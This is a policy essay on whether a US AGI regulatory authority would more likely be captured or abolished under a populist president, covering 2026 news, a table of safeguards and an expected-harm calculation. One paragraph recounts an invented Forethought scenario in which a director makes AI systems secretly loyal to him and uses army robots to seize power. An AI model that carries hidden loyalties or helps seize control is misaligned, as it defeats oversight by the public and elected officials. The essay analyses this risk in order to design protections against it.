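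The Tech Right has had more success in the White House. In May 2026 the administration was considering a plan for the government to review leading models for 90 days before release. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity was then called off with a few hours' notice, after a senior adviser and some technology executives objected. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that Trump weakened the review plan after David Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was too long. In the order he signed in June, Trump asks for up to 30 days. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported little progress even on a draft order for an organisation through which the leading AI companies would regulate themselves.

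Trump has also begun to talk about AI safety as populists talk about elites. In September he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, alongside climate change and the Russia investigation. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thinks Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the experts who warn about it as a familiar enemy. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reports that the administration was also casting the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, as the enemy. People inside AI companies fear that safety warnings will come to sound like opposition to Trump. An authority seen as opposing Trump would be in danger, since Lewis found that agencies are most at risk when their creators' opponents take power.

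All this makes neglect or abolition a serious possibility. But the populists who dislike AI companies don't want the government to leave those companies alone. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon would prefer Trump to limit AI by executive action, because legislation would be complicated and slow. A president who agreed with Bannon would find an authority that could refuse licences useful. The Tech Right opposes such powers in general, though some of its members might mind them less if the authority used them mainly against their competitors.

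Trump responded to the warnings by creating another body. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) describes the competition to lead it before it had its final name, the Super Intelligence Force. This is weak evidence that a populist would capture an AGI authority rather than abolish it, because the task force reports to the president and he has no need to capture it. But it suggests that a populist who rejects the experts' conclusions may still want his own organisation on the subject.

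Voters may give a populist another reason to keep a regulator. In November 2026, according to Gage, data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. The Tech Right's main campaign network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. But Gage warns that the success of the network's opponents is hard to separate from a Democratic wave that flipped more than 40 House seats. Voters may also oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills, without having an opinion on whether AI models should be licensed.

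The divisions matter most before an authority exists. Advisers who object to a draft order can stop it with a few phone calls, but they would need Congress to repeal a statute. If Congress created an authority, the same advisers would probably focus on choosing its director and limiting its work.

### Companies and the leader

Another objection is that companies may capture the leader before he can capture an authority. Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In December 2025, the Daily Herald reported that many of the companies trying to limit state AI laws had donated to Trump's inauguration or his White House ballroom. A White House spokesman told Basu that the president listens to many experts and that his openness to technology leaders has widened America's lead. That may be true,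 but the shorter review period shows that the industry can also get what it wants.

Companies with this much influence might prefer to have no authority, which would count against the argument that capture is likelier than abolition. Or they might want a captured authority, one that gave their models government approval and made it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

The industry is too divided for the objection to explain everything. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all called for more oversight, and Trump refused. His administration had already used export controls against Anthropic. So some investors have great influence over Trump, while some companies that build the models have much less.

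Licensing decisions could help show who controlled the authority. An authority that served the industry as a whole would approve nearly everything from established companies, whatever their politics, and impose its heaviest demands on newcomers. An authority that served the president would treat similar companies differently depending on their loyalty to him, and a company's treatment would change if it quarrelled with him. Both patterns could appear at once, since a president could give companies favourable treatment in exchange for their support.

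### When the president should be in charge

Trump said in September that the only control AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, adding "High IQ!" in brackets. This is technopopulist because it combines a populist appeal to strength with a technocratic appeal to intelligence. But there is a reasonable idea behind it, since somebody has to decide how much risk to accept from AI, and voters can remove a president but not the director of an insulated agency.

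In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the United States gathers advanced AI development into a single project and gives its director very broad authority. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, makes later systems secretly loyal to him and eventually uses the army's robots to overthrow the president. A president who knew what the director was doing and could dismiss him early might prevent this. Protecting the director from dismissal would therefore make it harder for a president to capture the authority, but easier for the director to do so.

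The case for elected control is stronger for priorities than for individual verdicts. A president should be able to tell the authority to check whether AI models help people make biological weapons before it studies job losses, or to relax a threshold he considers too strict. He has a much weaker claim to decide whether a particular company's model has passed a test. Some takeovers that look like capture are therefore legitimate, and estimates of how often capture happens should exclude them.

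British law offers a way to separate the two. The statute that made the Bank of England independent lets the Treasury give the bank directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but only by an order that goes before Parliament and lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. An AGI authority could have a similar rule. The president could overrule it only openly and with written reasons, not by telephoning the director, and would have to take responsibility for the result. A president who is himself the only guardrail doesn't have to explain his decisions.

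### Bodies too weak to capture

A leader has little reason to capture a body that can test models only with the companies' permission. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) stresses that the administration relies on voluntary cooperation and puts no formal requirements on developers. If an AGI authority resembled that system, it would most likely be neglected, and the system's testing centre already lacks some of the capacity it needs.

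But a weak body may not stay weak. After a serious accident, Congress might give it licensing powers within weeks, and the president at the time would fill the new posts. Hungary's Media Council shows how much the first appointments can matter. Forethought also expects less scrutiny in a crisis. A testing office with no tradition of independence and few experienced staff would be poorly prepared for powers that made it worth capturing.

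The argument for capture is therefore strongest for an authority that can refuse licences, holds powers the president can't easily get elsewhere, and has leaders he can dismiss. During a technopopulist presidency, such a body seems likelier to be captured than abolished, though nobody can say by how much, and this conclusion rests more on inference than on direct evidence. A body that only advises or tests is likelier to be neglected than captured or abolished. It is less clear what would happen under a leader like Trump, who says he already has the powers he needs. Axios called his approach a "shadow AI policy" in June because it shapes the industry case by case without clear rules. Such a leader might abolish a strong authority because it had rules.

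### Safeguards against abolition and capture

Protecting an AGI authority against abolition may do nothing to prevent its capture, or may even make capture worse, yet people who want the authority to last often ask for more protection. The table compares the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Effect on abolition | Effect on capture | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment in law | Makes it harder | Can shield a captor's appointees | Mistakes in the law last longer |
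| Protected budget | Makes it and hollowing out harder | Stops parliament from cutting off a captured body | Less control over spending |
| Split appointments | Little | Makes it harder | Vacancies and deadlock |
| Duty to publish | Little, but exposes hollowing out | Makes it easier to detect | May reveal dangerous details |
| Divided powers | Can leave small bodies that are easier to close | Makes it harder | Slower decisions |
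| Outside testing | Keeps some expertise alive | Makes it easier to detect | More people know the secrets |

Entrenchment means making a law harder to change than an ordinary one, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority. The US Congress can't bind its successors this way by statute, but repealing any American law already takes the House, the Senate and usually the president. This helps an authority's supporters until someone captures it by filling its posts. Opponents then need the same votes to undo the capture, and Poland's government has struggled because it lacks such votes. If the law expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, a captured authority would eventually lapse, as would an honest one with too few supporters to renew it.

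Licence fees could fund the authority so that a hostile legislature couldn't cut off its budget. But the authority would then depend on the companies that paid the fees, much as ANIA might come to depend on its private donors. A fixed levy on the whole industry would be safer than a fee for each approval, because the authority would gain nothing by granting one.

If several people share the power to appoint the authority's leaders, anyone trying to capture it has to win over or outlast all of them. Split appointments are hard to arrange in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that people appointed by congressional leaders can't exercise executive power, and after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss most of the appointees he disliked. This arrangement would work better in other countries, or at an American institute that investigates for Congress and doesn't issue licenses.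 The risk is deadlock, which a hostile government can cause deliberately by leaving seats empty, as happened at Mexico's information institute.

If the authority has to publish its reports, a rejected company can show that a similar model passed. The public can also tell when the authority is being hollowed out, because the reports stop. When a report describes how a model breaks into banks, the authority could send the full version to a committee of the legislature at once and publish the sensitive parts after the banks have fixed the flaw.

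Dividing powers guards against capture only if some of them go to people the president doesn't control, such as judges. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested to Curi that AI regulation might end up divided among federal agencies. That could put energy specialists in charge of AI in power stations, which makes sense, but the president would still control every agency whose head he could dismiss. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Dividing power slows decisions, which could be serious if a dangerous model were about to come out. One compromise would let the authority block any release for two weeks on its own but require a court's approval to block it for longer.

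Outside testing gives the public a second opinion. Kupor and other officials think that private audits reported to company boards could rival government oversight because of the consequences under securities law. A company that misled shareholders about an audit might indeed face expensive lawsuits, but securities law protects investors, and a model can endanger everyone else without hurting the share price. A company that chooses and pays its auditor may also get a lenient one. Forethought wants several independent groups to test how well models follow their rules, and developers to share powerful capabilities with more than one outside party. Sharing would make exclusive access much less valuable to whoever captured the authority, but a model could leak from any of the parties given access.

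An authority can also make itself a less attractive target by having its testers work on company servers and keep no copies of models, so that a ruler who took it over would get far less. But testers working this way might miss dangers that show up only when they can examine a model's internal workings.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It replies that he couldn't remove some of them alone, and that other safeguards might keep him from seeing an opportunity at all. This is persuasive for an ambitious politician who hasn't yet decided to seize power, but less so for one with a loyal legislature, who could repeal a duty to publish as easily as Fidesz rewrote the civil service law.

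### An invented example

Entrenching an authority could do harm, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that an authority causes no harm if it works as intended. Abolishing it causes 40 units of harm, because dangerous models come out untested. Capture causes 100, because a ruler approves his friends' dangerous models and uses the authority against his opponents. Entrenchment makes abolition much less likely, but a ruler who can't close the authority has more reason to take it over.

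| Outcome | Harm | Probability without entrenchment | Probability with entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 0 | 50% | 55% |
| Abolition | 40 | 20% | 5% |
| Capture | 100 | 30% | 40% |

Multiplying each harm by its probability and adding the results gives the expected harm:

- Without entrenchment: 0.20 × 40 + 0.30 × 100 = 38
- With entrenchment: 0.05 × 40 + 0.40 × 100 = 42

Entrenchment makes the authority more likely to work as intended but still raises expected harm. Out of 100 such authorities, 15 fewer are abolished, five more work as intended, and ten more are captured. Compared with abolition, the five that work avoid 40 units of harm each, or 200 in total, while the ten captures add 60 each, or 600 in total. The net increase is 400 units, or 4 per authority.

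To find the break-even point, let *A* be the harm from abolition and *C* the harm from capture. Entrenchment helps if

0.05*A* + 0.40*C* < 0.20*A* + 0.30*C*

Subtracting 0.05*A* and 0.30*C* from both sides leaves 0.10*C* < 0.15*A*, or *C* < 1.5*A*. With these probabilities, entrenchment reduces expected harm only if capture is less than 1.5 times as harmful as abolition. In the example, capture is 2.5 times as harmful, so entrenchment increases expected harm.

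The limit of 1.5 is the fall in the probability of abolition (15 points) divided by the rise in the probability of capture (10 points), so it depends on the authority's design. If split appointments and a duty to publish kept the probability of capture at 30 per cent despite entrenchment, expected harm would fall to 32. With the harms in the table, entrenchment is worthwhile if the other safeguards keep the probability of capture below 36 per cent. This is a reason to put those safeguards in place before entrenching the authority.

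The example leaves out two complications. Entrenchment may make capture longer-lasting as well as more likely. If an entrenched capture caused 130 units of harm instead of 100, expected harm with entrenchment would be 54. But a ruler who abolishes the authority may move its powers into his own office, which would make abolition nearly as bad as capture. If abolition caused 80 units of harm instead of 40, expected harm would be 46 without entrenchment and 44 with it, so entrenchment would reduce expected harm.

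People who accept the same probabilities can still disagree about entrenchment because they fear different things. Someone who worries mainly about a model that escapes control or helps to make a biological weapon may prefer a captured authority to none, because the ruler doesn't want a catastrophe either and his testers might still stop the worst models. For that person, entrenchment is clearly worthwhile. Someone who worries mainly about a ruler who can never lose power will put the harm from capture many times higher, and would rather see the authority close than serve him.
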